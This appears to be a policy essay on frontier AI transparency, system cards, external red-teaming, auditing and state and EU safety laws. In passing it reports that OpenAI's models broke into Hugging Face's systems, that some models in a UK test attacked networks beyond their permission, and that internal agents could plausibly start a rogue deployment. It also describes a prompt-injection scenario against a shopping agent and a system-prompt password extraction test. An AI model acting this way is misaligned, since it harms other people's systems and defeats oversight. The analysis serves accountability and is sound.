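Google missed this deadline with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it launched in late March 2025 and described as its most capable model. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) found no card for it on 9 April. Google had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. These pledges gave critics a written commitment to cite, though the practice had begun earlier, with OpenAI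 publishing its GPT-4 card four months before the first pledge.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google also told TechCrunch that it considered the release experimental. It published the model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

OpenAI was also late with the system card for its research tool Deep Research, publishing it about three weeks after releasing the tool in early February 2025. When it released GPT-4.1 that April, it said there would be no separate card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Meta published a safety report for Llama 4, but critics said it was short and lacked detail.

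Google and OpenAI each argued that the duty to publish did not yet apply, or did not apply to the model in question, but neither rejected the duty itself. The White House pledge left room for such arguments because it covered only models that advanced the state of the art. If a company can call a widely available model experimental, or say it is not at the frontier, it can decide for itself when a report is due.

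xAI went further in July 2025 by releasing Grok 4, which it presented as the world's most capable model, with no safety report at all. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but xAI published no results at the time. Researchers at rival labs objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release reckless and said it broke with the practice of other major labs, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible. xAI published a card in August, about six weeks after the release.

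The reaction to Grok 4 is among the best evidence that system cards had become a norm. Employees of competing companies criticised xAI for releasing the model without one. They are not on record as making similar criticisms in the disputes over safety frameworks. However, Marks and Barak were speaking for themselves, and their employers took no action. The reaction also doesn't show why xAI eventually published a report, which it may have planned to do all along.

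By 2026, most new models came with some combination of benchmark results, safety evaluations, system cards and technical reports, according to Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*. They found this documentation difficult to compare, because labs often test different things, or run the same test with different tools and settings. Some laws had also begun to require safety reports by then, so not all of this was voluntary.

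Frequent releases also make it harder to say which releases need their own report. In December 2025, OpenAI documented GPT-5.2 in an update to an older card. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* says the safety measures were largely the same as those in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. This saves repetition when little has changed, but a reader has to consult three documents to learn about one model's safety measures. Google published no separate card when it upgraded Deep Think in February 2026, even though the model's test scores rose sharply.

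A card can be hard to check even when it is long and published on time. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the best results in Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because those results depended on internal tools, very large amounts of computing power or settings that customers cannot use. The card also included a British government institute's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had placed this and other declines in safety under a reassuring headline. They saw similar problems in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

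Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a result that made its model look worse, since a company that treated the report as a formality would have left it out. But the complaint about presentation is fair, because the report is so long that few customers will reach the result.

### How much did transparency fall in 2025?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI companies three times on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is one that developers can adapt to many uses, and all frontier models are foundation models. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model and its risks, and how people use it after release. The index is therefore much broader than safety reports, and a company could test thoroughly for dangerous abilities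 and still score badly.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies or groups scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Main source of information | Public documents | Companies' reports | Companies' reports for 7, public documents for 6 |

The average fell by about 17 points between 2024 and 2025, almost to its starting level. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decline in transparency, but they changed the set of companies and the indicators between the two editions.

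Nine companies were scored in both years. Calculated from the published scores, their average fell from 55 to 49, which accounts for about 6 points of the overall 17-point fall. The other 11 points, about two-thirds of the total, come from changes in the list of companies, so they aren't evidence that any company became more secretive. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four that averaged 21.5 joined: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14).

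The new indicators probably explain some of the remaining third. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, while 36 were reworked and 55 were new. Some also became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by saying its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

The way the researchers collected information also matters. Companies that write their own reports can include facts that were not public before, and in 2025 they scored about twice as high as those that did not. Anthropic and Mistral wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the seven companies that wrote reports in both years barely fell, from 56 to 54.

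However, IBM and Writer, which sell AI to businesses, account for that stability. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other seven of the nine companies all fell. Six of those seven have been in every edition:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
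| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

These six companies were still more transparent on average than in 2023, but mainly because AI21 Labs and Amazon had started so low. The average for the frontier labs (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), whose models carry the greatest risks, rose from 44.5 when the index began to 52, then fell to 38. Harder indicators may partly explain the drop, but IBM was scored on the same ones and gained 31 points.

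Wan and colleagues also found that some companies had stopped disclosing things they used to disclose, which no change in the scoring can explain. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. It had also described in detail how it dealt with misuse of GPT-4, but the system card for its later model o3 had no equivalent description. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and no longer listed the kinds of behaviour it had tried to restrict in Llama 2. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the energy use and carbon emissions of training. Disclosure at these companies did decline, though by less than the headline figures suggest.

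One indicator comes close to measuring the norm for safety reports. A company met it by evaluating a model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. Only four of the thirteen companies did so in 2025: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google did not for Gemini 2.5. But twelve of the thirteen published evaluations of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the difference, since good capability results attract customers while evidence of risk could help someone suing the company.

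### Products built on the models

A company can turn a model that has a system card into an agent, a product that browses the web, writes software or makes purchases on its own. The AI Agent Index, a project led by the University of Cambridge, covers thirty leading agents, using information available up to the end of 2025.

According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, only four of the AI agents studied had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testing for 23.

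The underlying model's card cannot cover everything about an agent, though many of the other developers could point to one, since almost all the agents outside China run on GPT, Claude or Gemini. Suppose a company builds a shopping agent on a well-documented model and gives it the customer's password and credit card. Someone then hides an instruction in a web page telling the agent to buy a gift card and send the code to a stranger. Whether this works depends partly on the model, but also on whether the agent must ask the customer before paying, which only the company that built it can report. Security researchers have already shown that a malicious page can take control of a browser agent.

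Safety information was missing most often for browser agents, which worked with the most autonomy. The researchers could not find 64% of the information they looked for, compared with 43% for chat agents. System cards had become normal at a few companies that train frontier models, but the practice had barely spread to the companies building on those models.

### What made companies disclose more?

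The rise in scores from 2023 to 2024 is better evidence about causes than the later fall, because the indicators stayed the same between those two years. When the first edition came out, its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve. All eight developers scored in both years improved, by an average of 19 points.

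*The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the increase to the scoring process itself. During that process, companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added about 14 points to the average score. AI21 Labs published its first model card for Jurassic-2. The researchers had already scored that model in 2023, so the company's 50-point gain came entirely from disclosure. OpenAI, also scored on the same model both times, gained one point. Its only new disclosure was that it could not reliably detect text written by GPT-4.

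This points to outside pressure, but the public ranking may have mattered less than the direct request for a report. An earlier audit shows what the effect of a ranking might look like. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published the error rates of three companies' face recognition systems for different groups. A year later, those companies had greatly reduced the gaps, while two companies outside the first audit still had large ones. The transparency index shows no such contrast. The six developers that joined in 2024 averaged 57.5, only a point below the eight from the first edition. The comparison is imperfect because developers that released their models' weights tended to score higher, and three of the six newcomers had done so, compared with three of the other eight.

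Some developers also told Bommasani and colleagues that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A bank that builds a service on a model may be liable for the model's mistakes, so it has more reason to ask about training data and safety tests than someone using a chatbot at home.

Bommasani and colleagues expected that the index's specific targets would help employees who were pushing for more openness within their companies. Employees certainly helped get their companies to participate. The people the researchers thank for this in 2024 include Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI. An outside request probably made it easier for such people to get lawyers and executives to approve a disclosure. But neither edition describes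 those internal discussions, so it is impossible to say how many of the new disclosures depended on them.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of companies that agreed to write reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that refused risked only a lower score. One of them said its team was too busy.

The 2025 scores also give some support to the idea that frontier labs influence one another. With two exceptions, Anthropic satisfied every indicator that OpenAI did, and the two companies matched on 85 of the 100 indicators. One may have followed the other, people with similar training may have moved between them, or both may have faced the same lawsuits and competitors. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta all scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain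 little from a high one. If the race to the top applied to transparency in general, IBM's score of 95 should have put pressure on these five companies to catch up, but they all scored lower than they had the year before.

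## Did outside red-teaming and the sharing of test results take hold?

Most results in a system card come from a company testing its own model, so readers depend on its staff to choose hard tests and publish bad results. Outsiders can reduce that dependence, but people often use "safety testing" to mean several quite different practices.

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. In internal red-teaming, its employees try to get that help from the model. In outside testing, independent experts try the same thing with their own methods before release. Companies share results when one warns the others about a trick that got past its safeguards, or tests a rival's model and reports what it found. An auditor checks whether the company ran the tests it described, whether the results support its claim and whether the safeguards are switched on.

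### From GPT-4 to government testing

Internal red-teaming came first. Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic published methods for red-teaming language models in 2022, before governments were asking for them. Employees can have fuller access to a model than outsiders. For instance, they can test a "helpful-only" version, which the company has not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do.

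By June 2026, all the leading American labs were publishing some tests of this kind. The Future of Life Institute reviewed the documentation for nine companies' main models and found tests for cyberattack risks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found none at DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

Companies run the most demanding tests, such as human uplift trials, less regularly. In these trials, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its GPT-5 system card. A company may reasonably skip a slow and expensive trial for a small upgrade, but if it releases small upgrades every few months, it could go a long time without running one.

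OpenAI drew attention to outside testing with GPT-4. Before releasing the model in March 2023, it recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers and let the Alignment Research Center test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. The centre's evaluation team, which later became METR, found that early versions could not do this effectively, but the team could not fine-tune the model and did not get the final version. Former insiders also helped to start outside testing, as the team's leader, Beth Barnes, and the centre's founder, Paul Christiano, had both worked at OpenAI.

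Four months later, in July 2023, seven companies made eight public, voluntary commitments to the White House. These included red-teaming their models internally and externally, and sharing information about dangers with governments and one another. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

Governments then began testing models themselves. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. By the end of that year, the American institute and its British counterpart had published results from their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The American institute is now called CAISI, and the British one is called the AI Security Institute.

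### How well did companies keep the White House commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. Two researchers independently judged each of the 480 cases. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of them scored zero. (The results section also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes are consistent with 17%.)

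Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming for every risk in the commitments. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing non-public information with a government, because of their agreements with the US institute. All 16 companies got credit for belonging to an information-sharing forum, just for joining a consortium run by the US institute. Wang and colleagues could identify only seven that belonged to a forum that was sharing information about risks.

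Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry organisation, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned points for information sharing, but that indicator accounts for only about 3 points of the 33-point gap. The study also found that the first companies to sign the commitments scored higher than later ones, but this is nearly the same finding, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 37%, much like the companies that signed later. The Forum may have helped its members, or it may just have attracted large companies that already had safety teams and published a lot about their work.

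A low score means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in the company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. They ignored press reports and outside testers' accounts, and seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company might keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves, or be unable to disclose what it had told a government.

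The method could also be too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made neither automatically got full credit. And the scores cannot show whether the commitments changed what any company did.

### Who tests the models now?

Outside testing has broadened since the study's cut-off date. The Future of Life Institute asked companies to say who had tested their most capable public models and on what terms, and combined the answers with public documents. The table shows the four companies that had commissioned outside tests.

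| Company and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest continuous access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased version, including its full written reasoning | Not stated | Testers may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | US and UK institutes, Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio and others | Helpful-only or base version without filters | Two to three weeks | Findings from before release need approval |
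| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Version with safety filters off | Two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI and others | Helpful-only or base version without filters | Not stated | Not stated |

Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside tests. xAI's model card did not specify any, and the institute found no public mention of any at DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. So outside testing has hardly spread beyond four of the five leading American labs. Those four include Meta, which was not founded by safety-minded people.

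The number of testers is also a poor measure of their independence. Scale AI, for example, is on Meta's list, but Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. OpenAI named only the two government institutes and METR as having no financial ties to it or commercial dependence on it.

Outside testers have gained better access since GPT-4. Some of OpenAI's testers can now read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI gave the UK institute prototypes of its safeguards and details of how its monitors work. Testers who know how a safeguard works can look for its weak points directly instead of guessing. But none of the three companies that answered the survey's question about access reported allowing testers to fine-tune the model freely or examine its internal workings. This leaves a gap in the testing, because someone who stole the weights could retrain the model to remove its refusals.

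### Sharing results between rivals

Companies share much less with one another than with hired testers, at least in public. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Outsiders can't see how much the members have shared under it. Joint research through the Forum is easier to check. The Forum coordinated and helped pay for a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested how much language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work relevant to a biological threat. The control group had only the internet.

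OpenAI and Anthropic went further in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models and published the results in August.

| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tries to override them | About as well as OpenAI's best models, or slightly better |
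| Resisting jailbreaks | Generally worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding false statements, without web browsing | Refused up to 70% of questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more errors |
| Avoiding deceptive scheming | Sonnet 4 was among the best, with o3, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first |

In one of the instruction tests, the developer's hidden text contained a password, and the user asked for a poem whose first letters would spell it. Opus 4 wrote a poem that spelled "MUSHROOM" instead. In another test, the model's written reasoning correctly identified an attempt to extract the password, but its answer still revealed it.

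Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, cooperation with misuse and other behaviour, including rarer kinds such as whistleblowing. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies' reasoning models resisted misuse better than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. OpenAI accepted that Anthropic had found room for improvement. It said GPT-5, which it had launched before the results came out, did better on sycophancy and misuse.

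Each company let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products, and OpenAI reported tests on which Claude had beaten its own models. That is unusual in any industry. But both companies gave up little, because the models were already on sale, so the results could not delay a release. OpenAI also warned against sweeping comparisons, since each company knew better how to get good results from its own models than from its competitor's.

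The exchange does not seem to have become a regular practice. Both companies called it a pilot, and a year later the Future of Life Institute's survey listed no rival developer among the outside testers. Anthropic did release Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models for bad behaviour. Anyone can use it on a company's public model without that company's agreement, but without the relaxed safeguards that made the 2025 exchange more informative.

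### Have companies limited what outsiders can find and publish?

The best-known complaint is that testers get too little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test new models, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester said they had found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

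This reply is plausible for tests that a computer can run and mark, but automation helps less with dangers that nobody has thought to test for. The longest access that OpenAI and Google reported in 2026 was between two and three weeks, which is better than a few days but far short of six months. Other testers may have had less.

The timing of outside tests matters as much as their duration. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing GPT-5.5 only after the company had made the model widely available to its own staff. Meta said its outside tests came before wide internal use. The July 2026 breakout into Hugging Face's systems happened during internal use, although companies and governments had treated public release as the dangerous moment for most of the period since 2023. In its survey answers, OpenAI acknowledged that internal use can be risky and said it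 was accelerating work on safeguards for it. It also described an automated monitor that reviews what its coding agents do.

Outside testers also have limited resources. METR declined to test GPT-5.5 directly because it lacked capacity and was prioritizing a longer project with OpenAI. According to METR's list of its work, it has since tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their releases. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months.

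Readers often cannot tell how restricted a test was. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports that companies and outside testers published between 2023 and early 2025. Only seven gave any information about the testers' access and resources, and only three gave any about how testers were chosen or paid. None covered either subject fully. The study assessed only what the reports disclosed, so a report that left out these details could still describe a good test.

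Companies also keep considerable control over publication. OpenAI requires testers to get approval before publishing findings from pre-release testing, and it has the final say on what goes into its system cards. It says this protects confidential information, that it checks its summaries with the testers, and that payment never depends on the results. METR says OpenAI's review of one of METR's reports did not change the conclusions. Like OpenAI, Google has the final say on its summaries, and it says it checks testers' independence. The government institutes that test models also sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

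These replies answer the charge of direct censorship better than the worry about selective reporting. If two groups test a model and find nothing alarming, but a third finds a serious flaw, the company can truthfully publish long summaries of the first two tests and one vague sentence about the third. Testers who want access to the next model also have a reason not to complain.

Investigating an accident raises similar problems. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let METR investigate how its models had behaved. The plan allowed two days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's report as quoted in a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice because the data in earlier versions of their report had been too limited.

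Some restrictions may have good reasons. In a routine test that began in July 2026, the UK institute asked models to break into simulated networks, and some models went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of the 19 events and another lab's models for the rest. Deep access to capable models can now endanger other people's systems, so testers need better security. Companies could also use this risk as an excuse to give outsiders less access.

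At OpenAI, outside testers seem to have less time than they had for GPT-4, but they can see more. AI companies still decide which testers to invite and, in large part, what the public learns.

### From testing models to auditing companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts should verify companies' safety claims using confidential information, as financial auditors do with accounts. An auditor would examine the model and also how the company protects it, uses it internally and decides whether to release it. Several of the paper's 48 authors, including Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, once worked at OpenAI, so people who left a lab are again promoting a practice from outside.

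The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one particular system. The best auditing practice had reached this level by January 2026. The second level, a near-term goal for the leading labs under the proposal, requires auditors to see more confidential information and judge the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

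Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait a set period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They want standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Such rules matter more when audits become compulsory, because a company that must hire an auditor has an incentive to find a lenient one. An Illinois measure would make audits compulsory from 2028.

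Anthropic began publishing outside reviews of its own risk reports in October 2025, starting with METR's review of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was closer to an audit of several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they could not have made one that was hard to shut down.

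Unlike in some earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report. But they could remove confidential details, and any of them could have left the project without the public finding out. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither central nor easy to defend, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Readers therefore cannot tell from the report which lab was safest, and labs had less reason to compete on the results.

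METR receives donations, and says companies also give it access to models and free computing credits. Auditors can stop depending on companies for fees more easily than for access, because they need a lab's permission to audit its internal models unless a law requires the lab to allow it.

Insiders helped extend this kind of access. An Anthropic employee started a separate project in which a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring systems, and METR published the results in March 2026. OpenAI later gave outsiders similarly deep access to its own monitoring. It said it had fixed the weaknesses they found in its production safeguards, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

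Anthropic then pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and on 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's. This is much more direct evidence of one lab influencing another than the similar wording of two safety frameworks.

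So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have taken different steps to open themselves to outside assessors. In October, Anthropic gave METR's researchers employee-level access (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). METR has since published an assessment of how much AI sped up Anthropic's research that month. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of employee-level access.

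OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. It may therefore have been trying to satisfy the government as much as to match Anthropic. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase, so it could still give the assessors the access Altman promised.

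## Did the voluntary practices become law?

Anthropic hoped from the start that safety frameworks would feed into legislation. Its post on the third version of its RSP counted this as a success, citing California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. If that is right, voluntary practices may matter most as drafts of rules that companies cannot drop when inconvenient.

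California's SB 53 includes a finding that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which gave the RAISE Act its final form, contains the same finding. Both texts also state that some developers disclose too little, so disclosure has to be compulsory.

Besides company practice, SB 53 drew on a report about frontier AI written for California's governor, which emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Karnofsky's experience of policy discussions suggests why company practice still had so much influence. He found that officials cared enormously about whether a safety measure was feasible without slowing the industry, so it was much easier to require what developers already did.

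### What the rules require

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its heaviest duties are for "large" developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. New York copied most of these provisions.

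In the EU, the AI Act sets the legal obligations, and the Code of Practice is one way to meet them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies can also show compliance by other means. Most leading Western developers signed the Code, including Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, though the Act still applies to the company.

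| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement due from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
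| Framework | Describes the company's approach to ten subjects | Describes the same subjects "in detail" | State of the art, with measurable risk tiers and safeguards for each |
| Condition for going ahead with a model | Only what the company's own framework says | Only what the company's own framework says | The company must find the risks acceptable |
| Changing the framework | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days | The same | Write a changelog and give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days |
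| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small for these companies. Gallagher compares California's $1 million maximum with OpenAI's $730 billion valuation. Only the state attorney general can sue.

### What the laws copied and what they added

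SB 53 turned the system card into a legal duty. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new frontier model. A system card with this information is enough, so a company that already published good cards on time had little to change. A company that published three weeks late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would now be breaking the law if the model was large enough. Calling the model experimental would also make the delay harder to excuse than before, because the law counts any third-party access as a release unless it is meant mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

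California left out the most demanding part of the frameworks, which is also the part most likely to cost a company money. Most of the twelve published frameworks already had conditions for halting a release and for halting development, but neither is among SB 53's ten subjects. The closest requirement is that a company describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively itself.

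Legislators also dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits, which few companies were already undergoing. The audits would have started in 2030 under an earlier version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). That version also called for a safety protocol "in specific detail", while the final one only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject.

Other duties go well beyond the usual voluntary practice. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers and update them monthly on the investigation. They may not make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks. To operate a frontier model in New York, large developers will also have to file a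 disclosure statement naming their major owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, has broad power to write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Both states require companies to report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but they define those incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was reported hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The incident might still have qualified under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. But the deception must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occur outside a test designed to bring it out.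 California law therefore may not have required OpenAI to report one of the year's most serious accidents.

The EU Code adds the most to companies' voluntary practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". For example, companies must estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next risk tier. After release, they must usually give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including any reasoning it writes out and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases. By contrast, OpenAI's terms for testing before release require testers to get its approval to publish.

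### Does any of these laws require a company to stop?

Karnofsky accepts that requiring companies to have something like an RSP has become a substantial part of the most promising regulation. But he wrote in February 2026 that governments had not come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain circumstances. One critic replied that the EU Code already did this. Under its Measure 4.2, companies "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using a model if they have determined its systemic risks are acceptable.

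The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, supports the critic on pausing. It sets out an if-then commitment that covers development as well as release. A company first defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one its model has not reached. It says what safeguards each tier will need and why these would keep the risk acceptable. It then tests the model and allows a safety margin, in case the tests have underestimated what the model can do or someone gets around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess it again.

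Karnofsky has a better case on specific safeguards. The Code lists filters, staged access and other methods as examples, and lets each company choose. It is stricter about security, where a company that departs from the listed measures must achieve the same objectives another way. The company must protect against insiders and against outside attackers who are not backed by a state. That requirement doesn't explicitly mention state-backed thieves, the attackers Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not stop without pausing.

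The company also decides what counts as acceptable. Suppose a lab's framework says the lab will not release a model that helps novices make a biological weapon unless it has a strong classifier in place. A new model can give that help, but the classifier is not ready. The lab could wait, or it could rewrite the tier to cover only models that help with every stage of the work. Under the Code, it would have to explain the change, justify the new tier and show the AI Office the full text. The Commission can demand information or access to the model, and can order a recall. Whether the lab had to stop would then depend on whether officials were willing and able to challenge its judgement. The independent experts who led the chapter's drafting thought the AI Office needed many more people, including 100 in its safety unit.

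The critic also pointed out that the California and New York laws require companies to follow their frameworks, and asked Karnofsky how a law that would have kept Anthropic's promise in place would differ. Such a law would have to require the promise itself or restrict its removal, because the existing laws let a company change its framework at will. If a framework filed under SB 53 contains a promise to pause, the attorney general can enforce it only until the company removes it and publishes a justification. Anthropic published thousands of words of justification when it dropped its promise in February 2026.

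Two state legislatures came closer to requiring restraint than Karnofsky suggests. California's SB 1047, passed in 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's RAISE Act had a similar ban when it passed in June 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and the version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated doesn't include the ban. The rules that survived were the ones closest to what companies were already doing.

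### Anthropic's second framework

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, although it could have used its RSP. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control.

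Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, objects that this compliance framework is much thinner than the RSP was. She writes that it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Yet of the two documents, only the framework could be enforced. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic followed it, because it required little.

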